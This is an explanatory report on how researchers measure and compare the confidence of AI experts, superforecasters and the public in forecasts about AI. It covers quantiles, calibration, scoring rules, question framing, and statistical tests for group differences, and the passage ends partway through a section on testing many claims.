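# Expertise and Confidence in Forecasts About AI

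## What confidence in a forecast means, and who counts as an expert

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when they will do it, and how they will affect work, science and safety. Researchers collect them through surveys, tournaments and standing panels. They put the same questions to people who work on AI, to members of the public, and sometimes to people who have forecast other subjects well. Forecasters vary in how confident they are, though the groups' central estimates tend to get more attention. People who know AI well may be more or less confident than people who do not. The confidence gap is the difference in confidence between these two groups on one claim, which is a single statement or quantity about AI that people forecast. To measure it, researchers have to decide what confidence is and who counts as an expert, and they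 have done both in several ways.

### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose Anna and Ben both forecast the year in which a robot will first be able to do all the work of a hospital nurse. Anna sees a 25% chance that this happens by 2036, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2045. Ben's years for the same three chances are 2030, 2040 and 2070. Statisticians call these years quantiles. A quantile is the value that the truth has a given probability of not exceeding, in this case as judged by the forecaster. The 50% quantile is the median. Anna and Ben both have a median of 2040, so anyone who saw only their medians would think they agreed.

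Anna and Ben differ in their outer quantiles. Each person's 25% and 75% years are the ends of a subjective interval, a range that the person expects to contain the true value with a given probability (here 50%). The interval width is nine years for Anna and forty for Ben. A narrower interval means more confidence, so by this measure Anna is much more confident than Ben.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked AI researchers and US adults when an AI system will exist that has experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. In the version of the question that gave a probability and asked for a year, the median answer at 50% was 2050 in both groups. At 90%, it was 2100 among the researchers and 2075 among the public, so the researchers allowed more for a late date. This comparison needs some caution because the figures are group medians at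 each probability rather than any one person's interval, and respondents to this version could not answer "never".

### Three things called confidence

Besides interval width, people use "confidence" to mean two other things. One is extremity, which is how far a stated probability (the chance a person gives that an event will happen) is from 50% in either direction. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally extreme. The other is self-rated confidence, a person's direct answer when asked how sure they are.

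Anna and Ben can rank differently on each of these without contradicting themselves. Suppose Anna thinks that if the robot nurse has not arrived by mid-century, some obstacle will probably prevent it from ever arriving. She then gives only an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, while Ben, who has no such worry, gives 95%. They are then asked to rate how sure they are from 0 to 10. Anna answers 4 because she is thinking of how easily the 2040 estimate could be wrong, and Ben answers 7 because he feels that his wide range covers the plausible dates.

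| Measure | Anna | Ben | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by end of 2030 | 5% | 25% | Anna |
| Probability of arrival by end of 2040 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Probability of arrival by end of 2100 | 80% | 95% | Ben |
| Width of 50% interval | 9 years | 40 years | Anna |
| Self-rating out of 10 | 4 | 7 | Ben |

Neither person changes their mind across the top three rows, yet Anna is more confident for one date and Ben for another. A researcher who compared them on a single date could report that either was the more confident forecaster, depending on the date.

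Some evidence suggests that real people are this inconsistent. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) had 242 people estimate their own score on a picture-recognition test and then express their certainty about that estimate in several ways, including a seven-point scale, a small bet and a 90% interval. The average correlation between these measures was only about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for simulated people who each held one coherent belief, with similar noise added. Among basketball fans forecasting a real game, it was about 0.2. A confidence gap in self-ratings may therefore not reappear in interval widths.

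### Speed, agreement and accuracy are separate matters

How soon a forecaster expects AI to advance is separate from how confident they are, though the two are easily confused. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, affordable AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work). Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, a group of people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Judging whether they are more confident in their date than the experts would require their outer quantiles, such as the dates to which they assign 25% and 75% chances.

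Agreement within a group is also different from confidence. Ten people could each be certain of a different year, or all give the same year while being unsure of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes within-forecaster uncertainty, the spread of outcomes that one person considers possible, from between-forecaster disagreement, the spread of central forecasts across people. Experts in the study forecast what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of them gave medians between 9% and 30%, which shows how much they disagreed. The median expert's own 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, a similar range, but one that shows how unsure a typical expert was. Across all the questions that allowed such a split, disagreement and uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation.

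In late 2025 the panel's median expert forecast that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, a score the median expert had expected for 2030. The median forecast for 2026 was far too low, but an expert who had given a wide range around 14% made a smaller mistake than one who had given a narrow range around the same median.

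### Calibration and hit rate

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often forecasts come true. Suppose Anna forecasts ten quantities and gives a 90% interval for each. If she is well calibrated, about nine intervals will contain the true value. The share of intervals that contain the true value is her hit rate. If only five do, her hit rate is 50%, and her intervals were probably too narrow for what she knew. The same check works for probabilities. If she gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen.

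Ten forecasts are a small sample. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated person would still score seven hits or fewer about 7% of the time through bad luck, but five or fewer less than 0.2% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated. If the robot nurse arrives in 2060, Anna's interval has missed, but she had allowed a 50% chance of a miss. This is a particular problem for AI forecasts, because many of the interesting dates are decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

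Forecasters can also achieve a high hit rate by giving very wide intervals. Ben could give the years 2027 to 3000 for everything and hardly ever miss. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) therefore also look at the width of the interval and its error, which is the distance from its midpoint to the truth. In their example, one person estimates a house's price at $480,000 to $520,000, another estimates $200,000 to $800,000, and the house sells for $525,000. Only the wide interval contains the price, yet many buyers would rather have had the narrow one. An expert who gives narrow intervals may therefore be overconfident or may know more, and width alone doesn't show which.

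### Three kinds of overconfidence

A forecaster's confidence can be measured without knowing the outcome. Overconfidence is confidence beyond what the facts justify. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that researchers had been using the word for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others. Overprecision is being too certain about what the truth is, with intervals too narrow or probabilities too extreme for what one knows. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe overprecision as concentrating too much probability around a favored answer.

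A person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, imagine a student who is sure of having scored below 60% and come last in the class, but who actually scored 75% and finished near the average. The student has underestimated and underplaced the score, but has also been overprecise. Moore and Healy also report that people tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tasks while believing that they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. They explain that people have imperfect information about themselves and even less about others, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others.

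Of the three, only overprecision can be detected from forecasts about AI alone, once enough outcomes are known. To detect overestimation, a researcher would also have to ask forecasters how well they think they did (how many of their ten intervals will contain the true value, for instance). To detect overplacement, the researcher would have to ask how they think they rank. When forecasters give probabilities for single yes-or-no events, overprecision and overestimation cannot be told apart because, as Moore and Healy point out, a person who is too sure of one answer has both been overprecise and overestimated their performance on that item.

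Psychologists disagree about how much people prone to one of these errors are also prone to the others. Li and colleagues found mixed evidence that overconfidence is a consistent trait. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) reports a stable core common to all three forms. Even if that finding is right, one group could still be more overconfident than another on some measures and less on others.

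### Who counts as an expert

AI has no licensing exam to identify experts, so each study sets its own criteria. The usual criterion is publication. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) counted as an expert anyone who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and Dreksler and colleagues recruited their researchers in much the same way. Murphy and colleagues defined experts more broadly, aiming for the people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult. Their 339 experts comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) accepted people who had published at one of five conferences and also people who simply identified themselves as AI researchers.

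The choice of who counts as an expert matters for a study of confidence. Researchers who publish conference papers know how AI systems work, but forecasting employment or electricity demand requires other knowledge too. Relying on self-description has a more awkward flaw, since people who are sure of their own knowledge are presumably quicker to call themselves experts, and the criterion may then select for the confidence being studied.

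In this report, an AI expert is someone researchers chose for a study because of their published research, job or policy work in AI. A non-expert is someone without special knowledge of the subject asked about, so the label can change with the question. For example, a researcher who trains language models may know little about the philosophy of consciousness. "The public" means a sample from the general population, and these samples differ. The 1,400 members of the public in Murphy and colleagues' panel were largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population. They had probably had more practice at this sort of task than the average person.

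### Superforecasters

Knowing a field and forecasting it are different skills. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an early survey of AI researchers, cautions that its own respondents may forecast poorly, because experts in a long study of politics predicted outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did. It also gives a reason for hope, since progress in computing and several other technologies has followed fairly regular trends that experts could use.

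Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of AI. Most of those in Murphy and colleagues' panel finished in the top 2% in a given year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe how an organizer can find such people by starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2% when the outcomes are known. A top score is good evidence that someone can forecast events months away, but weaker evidence that they can forecast events in 2050.

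Superforecasters are non-experts in the strict sense because they lack knowledge of the field, but grouping them with the public would hide what they are good at. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study outside AI in which a researcher asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of economic development programs two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters gave better ranges, which suggests that their skill may lie partly in judging how confident to be.

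### Two expectations about knowledge

There are two plausible views of how knowledge should affect confidence. On the first, knowledge rules out possibilities, so experts should be more confident. Suppose Anna is a robotics engineer. She knows how badly today's robot hands cope with a restless patient, so she can rule out 2030, and perhaps she has seen enough of the research to doubt that the problem will last past 2045. Ben, who knows none of this, can rule out very little.

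But Anna's training could just as easily have widened her range. She might know of five unsolved problems and have no idea when any of them will be solved, while Ben has seen one impressive video. The psychologist David Dunning, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, argues that people without expertise lack the knowledge they would need to notice what they are missing. McKenzie and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and Prims and Moore think both occur: knowledgeable people judge the limits of their knowledge better, and expertise also tends to make their judgments more precise.

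If both operate, the balance between them could well vary with the claim. An expert who forecasts next year's data center capacity can count the sites under construction, which should narrow the range. An expert who forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence has nothing comparable to count. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when it will come.

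## How confidence is elicited and turned into a number

Researchers can't observe how sure someone is, so they have to ask. The format of the question limits what people can answer and affects the resulting number. When experts and non-experts end up with different numbers, they may hold different beliefs, or they may only be using the format differently.

### Sliders, verbal scales and "not sure"

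The most direct question is "How confident are you in your forecast?", answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Anna's and Ben's self-ratings of 4 and 7 out of 10 would become 40 and 70, and a researcher could average such answers by group directly. But it is hard to say what the answers measure, because the scale has no unit and no outcome could show that Anna should have answered 55. Some people also avoid the ends of any scale, and others leave the slider near where it started.

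A slider is even more ambiguous when the forecast is yes or no. Say Ben predicts the robot nurse will arrive by 2040 and puts his confidence at 30. He probably means he is only a little sure. But as a probability, 30% would mean he thinks his answer is probably wrong, so he should have predicted the opposite. Some researchers avoid this problem by starting the scale at 50%, which stands for a pure guess.

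Verbal scales offer phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" instead of numbers. People find these phrases easy to use but disagree about what they mean, so researchers often attach a band of percentages to each. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, "unlikely" meant 10–40% and "even chance" meant 40–60% in questions about whether AI systems would explain their decisions accurately. A researcher can convert "unlikely" to the middle of its band, 25%, and score confidence as the distance from 50%, which is 25 points. But someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 39% get the same score. Researchers can instead count the people who choose the outermost phrases. For each of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, at most 55% of the AI researchers chose "very likely" or "very unlikely".

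Many surveys also let people answer "not sure". The share who do so is a rough measure of low confidence, but leaving them out of the averages changes who is being compared. Suppose 40 of 100 members of the public choose "not sure", and the other 60 give probabilities that are an average of 35 points from 50%. Of 100 experts, 10 choose "not sure", and the other 90 average 30 points from 50%. Among those who gave a number, the public looks more confident. If everyone who chose "not sure" had answered 50% instead, the averages would be 21 points for the public and 27 for the experts, and the experts would look more confident.

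### A single probability

Asking for a probability removes some of this vagueness. The respondent reads a description of an event, such as the arrival of the robot nurse by 2040, and types a percentage. If p is the answer written as a fraction, extremity is

|p − 0.5|

An answer of 90% has an extremity of 0.4, on a scale that runs from 0 to 0.5.

Entropy is another way to turn the same answer into a measure of confidence. It expresses how much uncertainty a probability leaves, in units called bits, so a lower entropy means more confidence:

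H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a yes-or-no event, an answer of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and an answer of 90% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Extremity and entropy always put answers in the same order of confidence, but they space them differently. Moving from 50% to 59% adds 0.09 to extremity, and so does moving from 90% to 99%. Entropy falls by 0.02 bits in the first case and by 0.39 bits in the second, because the second move cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

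The choice between extremity and entropy can change which group appears more confident on average. If one pair of forecasters answers 99% and 50%, and another pair both answer 75%, the first pair has slightly lower average extremity, measured as distance from 50% (0.245 against 0.25), and so appears less confident. But the first pair appears more confident when measured by entropy, because its average is lower (0.54 bits against 0.81).

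Entropy also works when there are more than two outcomes, where distance from 50% makes little sense. The researcher adds up −p log₂ p across the outcomes. Someone who gives three scenarios probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 1.16 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, for someone who gives each scenario a third.

Neither formula shows what a person meant by 50%. Anna might have weighed the evidence and concluded that the chances are even. Someone else might type 50 because "fifty-fifty" is what people say when they have no idea, a habit discussed in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999). Both people have an extremity of zero, which seems reasonable, since neither leans either way. But the ambiguity is a problem when a researcher wants to know what a group believes. If experts think an event has a 2% chance and many non-experts answer 50% because they have no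 idea, the non-experts' average will be much higher, and it will look as though they expect the event. One remedy is to ask about several dates. Anna gave 5% for 2030, 50% for 2040 and 80% for 2100, whereas a person with no idea might well answer 50% each time.

### Several quantiles

For a quantity or a date, researchers can ask for several quantiles. On the panel run by Murphy and colleagues, participants usually give three, at 25%, 50% and 75%. They see background information, any past values and an explanation of quantiles, then drag points on a chart or type numbers into boxes. The interval width is the highest value minus the lowest.

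Plain width can mislead when a quantity has a long upper tail, as investment and computing power do. Suppose Anna's 50% interval for annual investment in AI runs from $100 billion to $200 billion, and Ben's runs from $400 billion to $600 billion. Anna's interval is half as wide in dollars. But her upper value is double her lower one, while Ben's is only one and a half times as large. Width on a log scale captures this:

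ln(upper value) − ln(lower value)

It is 0.69 for Anna and 0.41 for Ben, so Ben is now the more confident of the two.

Measuring an interval's width in percentage points rather than as a ratio affects comparisons between experts and the public, because the groups' central forecasts differ. In Murphy and colleagues' study, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. If both were unsure by the same factor, the expert's interval would be almost twice as wide in percentage points.

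Log width is undefined if the lower value is zero. For dates, it only makes sense to take the logarithm of the time remaining, since the logarithms of 2036 and 2045 are almost equal.

Even the way people are asked for the two ends of an interval affects their overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) elicited 80% intervals for facts in several formats. Some people gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave the two ends separately, as a value they were 90% sure the answer exceeded and a value they were 90% sure it fell below. A third format added a median. All three formats describe the same interval, but people were most overconfident when they gave a single range, less so when they gave the ends separately, and least so when they also gave a median. This is probably because each extra question makes people think again and recall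 something they had overlooked.

Researchers can't safely compare the confidence of experts who gave three quantiles in one survey with that of members of the public who gave a single range in another. The difference in format alone could make the public look overconfident.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Questions about when something will happen come in two forms. A fixed-year question gives a date and asks for a probability, such as "How likely is the robot nurse by 2040?" A fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks for a date, such as "By what year is the robot nurse 50% likely?" Anna answers 50% to the first and 2040 to the second, and both answers express the same belief. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the two forms as logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on a person's curve, but the AI researchers who took that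 survey in 2016 did not treat them as equivalent.

The 2023 survey repeated the comparison on a larger scale, randomly assigning each AI researcher to one of the two forms. Half saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half saw periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the first group gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

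These forecasts record what AI researchers thought in October 2023, but the size of the framing effect is still informative. The survey assigned people to the two groups at random, so their real beliefs should have been about the same. Yet the groups' forecasts differed by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the previous survey in 2022. Fixed-year questions had also produced later dates in the earlier surveys. The organizers did not know which form of question was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

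A change of wording had an even larger effect. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, the dates should have been close. Smaller differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

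All of these respondents were published AI researchers. If the form of the question can double their forecast horizon, a difference of ten or fifteen years between experts and the public means little unless both groups were asked the question in the same form.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three answers give three points, but researchers often want the whole distribution, for instance to find a 25% date that nobody asked about. In both the 2016 and the 2023 survey, they filled in the rest with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Two numbers fix each curve. The shape k sets how lopsided it is, and the scale θ stretches it over time. If F(t) is the probability that the curve gives to arrival within t years, the researcher picks the k and θ that make

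[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

as small as possible, where each t is a number of years and each p is the person's probability for it. This is the method of least squares.

Suppose Carla, an AI researcher, gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 15 and a 90% chance within 35. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 9 years passes within one percentage point of all three. This curve gives a 50% interval from about 9 to about 24 years. It also implies that Carla, if asked about fixed years, should give a chance of roughly 31% for 10 years, 65% for 20 and 97% for 50.

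The curve adds assumptions that Carla never stated. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent someone who thinks the event may never happen. No gamma curve fits Anna's 75% by 2045 and 80% by 2100 well. When respondents in 2023 typed "never" or "infinity" as a number of years, the researchers entered 100 million years.

Murphy and colleagues use gamma curves for quantities with a limit on only one side, and beta curves for percentages and other quantities with limits on both sides. They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, because participants give no information about the range below their 25% value or above their 75% value.

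The researchers combine individual curves by taking the mean probability at each date. The resulting curve reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. The ranges in the surveys' charts of milestones come from these averaged curves, so they don't show how confident a typical AI researcher was.

### Paying people to say what they believe

Respondents can type any number without penalty, and some may exaggerate to seem knowledgeable or hedge to avoid looking foolish. A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

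The best-known proper rule for probabilities is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose Anna believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her score will be 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and she can expect 0.21 on average. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. If her true belief is q and she reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when she is honest.

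Without the square, the penalty would be the distance between p and o. Anna would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best by claiming to be certain.

Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for probabilities and a different proper scoring rule for quantiles. For a 25% quantile, the penalty is a quarter of the distance between the forecast and the true value if the true value is higher, and three quarters of that distance if it is lower. If Ben's 25% value is 9, he loses 1 point if the truth is 13 and 3 points if it is 5. He therefore minimizes his expected penalty by giving the value he thinks the truth has a 25% chance of falling below.

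These guarantees hold when the payment rises and falls steadily with the score. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to report forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. A bold forecaster has a better chance of finishing first than a cautious one.

Distant dates further weaken the incentive to report honestly. If Anna is paid $100 × (1 − Brier score) and reports 50% when she believes 70%, she gives up an expected $4. If the money arrives in 24 years and she discounts future money at 5% a year, that loss is worth about $1.25 to her today. She may also doubt that the organizers will still be around to pay. For a claim about 2050, then, a proper scoring rule serves mostly as a reminder to be careful, and honest reporting depends on other motives.

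Some claims never resolve. The organizers describe the panel's question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies as too subjective to score, so they offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations. The prizes give people a reason to argue well, but not to report their probabilities accurately.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

One way to score forecasts about a vague claim is to have people predict how a group will later judge it. In the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human workers. Participants then forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The organizers plan to survey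 the panel in December 2030 to get the actual percentages.

The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the organizers' report first presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (LEAP is the panel's acronym), the pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the question had not asked for forecasters' own probabilities. The article distinguishes three easily confused questions and shows that one person, reasoning perfectly, would answer them differently.

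Suppose this person gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel may misjudge it. They give "rapid" a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. They expect 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't.

| Question | This person's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
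| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 37% |

The middle figure is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%. The last figure answers the question the panel asked. It is the average of 49 and 13 votes, weighted by 23% and 77%, which titotal rounds to 35%. This average is the best answer when the penalty is the squared error. If the penalty were the distance from the true share, the best answer would be 13 votes, or 23%.

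Someone who forecasts that 50% of panelists will choose "rapid" might be certain that the panel will split evenly. Someone else might give the same forecast because they have no idea whether progress will be rapid but expect the panel to be unanimous either way. The number alone therefore doesn't show how sure either forecaster is.

It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The full item ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster who answered it later admitted misreading it. The public answered the same item, and titotal doubts that many of them understood it correctly.

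The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a question about the panel's verdict can be scored even when a direct question can't. Asking about the verdict also separates a stubborn forecaster's own opinion from what that person expects their peers to say. The item was one of 18, so the error had little effect on the report's main findings.

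These points are fair, and titotal accepts much of the defense. They justify asking about the panel in addition to the direct question, but not instead of it. The article suggests asking first for the forecaster's own probabilities, then for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and finally for the share of panelists who would agree if the forecaster turned out to be right.

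A later survey came closer to this. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked for the year, assuming this happened. The first answer is a real probability, though still one about a panel's verdict. Splitting the question also accommodates people who think the event may never happen, but it makes the dates easy to misread. A forecaster who gave the median expert's answers, an 80% chance and a middle date of 2050, would put the chance of such agreement by 2050 at only 40%.

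### Distortions that may differ between the groups

Distortions in reported confidence mainly harm comparisons between experts and non-experts when they affect the two groups differently, as rounding probably does. A person who rounds to the nearest 10% reports a 4% chance as 0% and looks certain. Another who regards 5% as the smallest sensible answer reports 5% even for a one-in-a-million risk.

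The way a question is asked can matter even more when the event is rare. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. The paper suggests that AI researchers might be less susceptible to this effect because of their quantitative training, but it did not test this.

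Some answers are incoherent, meaning they can't all be true together. The chance that something happens within 20 years can't be lower than the chance that it happens within 10. Yet 196 of the 2,778 AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a lower probability for a later date. Seven of them also gave probabilities that added to 100% across the dates, as if the dates were competing options. Others typed a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. Experts make such mistakes too, and the public might make more of them if asked the same questions.

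Researchers usually delete or repair incoherent answers. On the panel, Murphy and colleagues adjusted or removed less than 1% of forecasts. They also excluded the 0.5% of experts and 2.5% of public participants who rushed through the surveys and wrote almost nothing to explain their forecasts. These checks catch only the obvious cases. For example, a participant who enters 20% for all three quantiles passes the coherence test because the values never decrease. The resulting interval has zero width, so a careless answer counts as perfect confidence.

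Many people are also unfamiliar with quantiles. Someone who takes the 25% and 75% values to be the worst and best cases will give too wide an interval and seem unsure, while someone who takes them to be a small margin of error around the best guess will seem overconfident. These misreadings are presumably more common among the public, since superforecasters have had years of practice with probabilities and many AI experts use statistics at work. They could make the public's average interval too wide or too narrow.

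Murphy and colleagues looked for signs that weaker forecasters were distorting the public's results. They compared the panel forecasts of members of the public with the same people's accuracy in earlier studies, and found only weak relationships. But this comparison tested only how much AI progress people forecast, and people who misread the quantiles could give a sensible median and still give a range of the wrong width.

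## Statistical methods for comparing the confidence of experts and non-experts

Most studies of the confidence gap collect several answers from each person. The data form a grid with a row for each person, a column for each claim and a confidence score in each cell. In this invented example, three AI experts and three non-experts rate how sure they are of four forecasts, from 0 to 100.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Average |
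|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (expert) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Carla (expert) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| Dev (expert) | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Ben (non-expert) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 62.5 |
| Ella (non-expert) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Farid (non-expert) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Confidence gap | 40 | 20 | 0 | −10 | 12.5 |

The experts are 12.5 points more confident on average. To judge whether chance could easily explain this gap, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant. If a researcher treats the 24 ratings as independent, the p-value is about 3%.

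But the ratings are not independent. Anna is 10 points above the expert average on every claim, so a researcher who has seen three of her ratings learns little about experts in general from the fourth. Suppose all six people rated each claim twice and gave the same answers both times. The same calculation would use 48 ratings, and the p-value would fall to about 0.2% even though the repeated answers added no information. A researcher who instead compares one average per person gets a p-value of 20%.

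Those averages don't show how much the gap in confidence depends on the claim. Experts are 40 points more confident on claim 1, but non-experts are more confident on claim 4. Four other claims might have given quite a different average. Testing whether the average of the four gaps differs from zero, with each gap as one data point, gives a p-value of 0.34.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, write that psychologists often average over or ignore one side of such a grid so that they can use familiar tests. Judd and his colleagues think this causes many failures to replicate experiments. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that, in extreme cases, this kind of analysis produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended. A test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time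 could give one at least half the time.

### Comparing two groups on one claim

When a study compares the groups on a single claim, each person contributes one answer and simpler tests are enough. Welch's t-test compares the two averages:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each group, m is the mean, s is the standard deviation (roughly, how far answers typically lie from the mean) and n is the number of people. The denominator is the standard error, which is how much the gap between the two means would typically vary by chance from one pair of samples to the next.

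Suppose 100 experts have a mean confidence of 62 with a standard deviation of 20, and 400 members of the public have a mean of 56 with a standard deviation of 28. The gap is 6 points with a standard error of 2.4, so t is about 2.5 and the p-value is about 1.5%.

The older Student's t-test assumes that answers are equally spread out in both groups. This assumption can mislead in surveys of experts, who are usually the smaller group. If the two standard deviations in the example were swapped, the correct standard error would be 3.0, but Student's test would give 2.4, making the gap look more certain than it is.

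The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses only the order of the answers. The researcher ranks everyone from least to most confident and adds up the ranks of one group. On claim 1 in the table, all three experts rank above all three non-experts. Of the 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, two separate the groups completely. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, so even complete separation is not significant with so few people.

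Welch's test and the rank-sum test can disagree when a few answers are very large. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers and the public had the same median date, 2050, for AI systems with experiences of their own. The means were later, 2101 for researchers and 2179 for the public, because some people gave dates centuries away. Welch's test on the means gave a p-value of 0.5%. A rank-sum test on everyone's central dates, including dates estimated for people who had given probabilities for fixed years, gave a p-value of 38%. The public's mean is later than the researchers' largely because of a minority with very late dates, which have little weight in a rank test.

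Researchers should report an effect size as well as a p-value, because a p-value doesn't show how large a gap is. With 10,000 people in each group, a gap of one point could be statistically significant. The simplest effect size is the gap itself with a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.2 to 10.8 points in the example of 100 experts and 400 members of the public. This interval describes the researcher's uncertainty about the gap, not the forecasters' confidence. Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation within the groups, here about 26.6, which gives 0.23. It allows comparisons between studies that used different scales.

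Another effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen expert is more confident than a randomly chosen non-expert, counting ties as half. If the answers in the example follow bell curves, this chance is about 57%, so the groups overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues report this kind of comparison for how much AI progress people expect, but not for how confident people are.

### Testing many claims separately

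A researcher can repeat Welch's test for each claim, but each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. If experts and non-experts are equally confident on all of 20 claims and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

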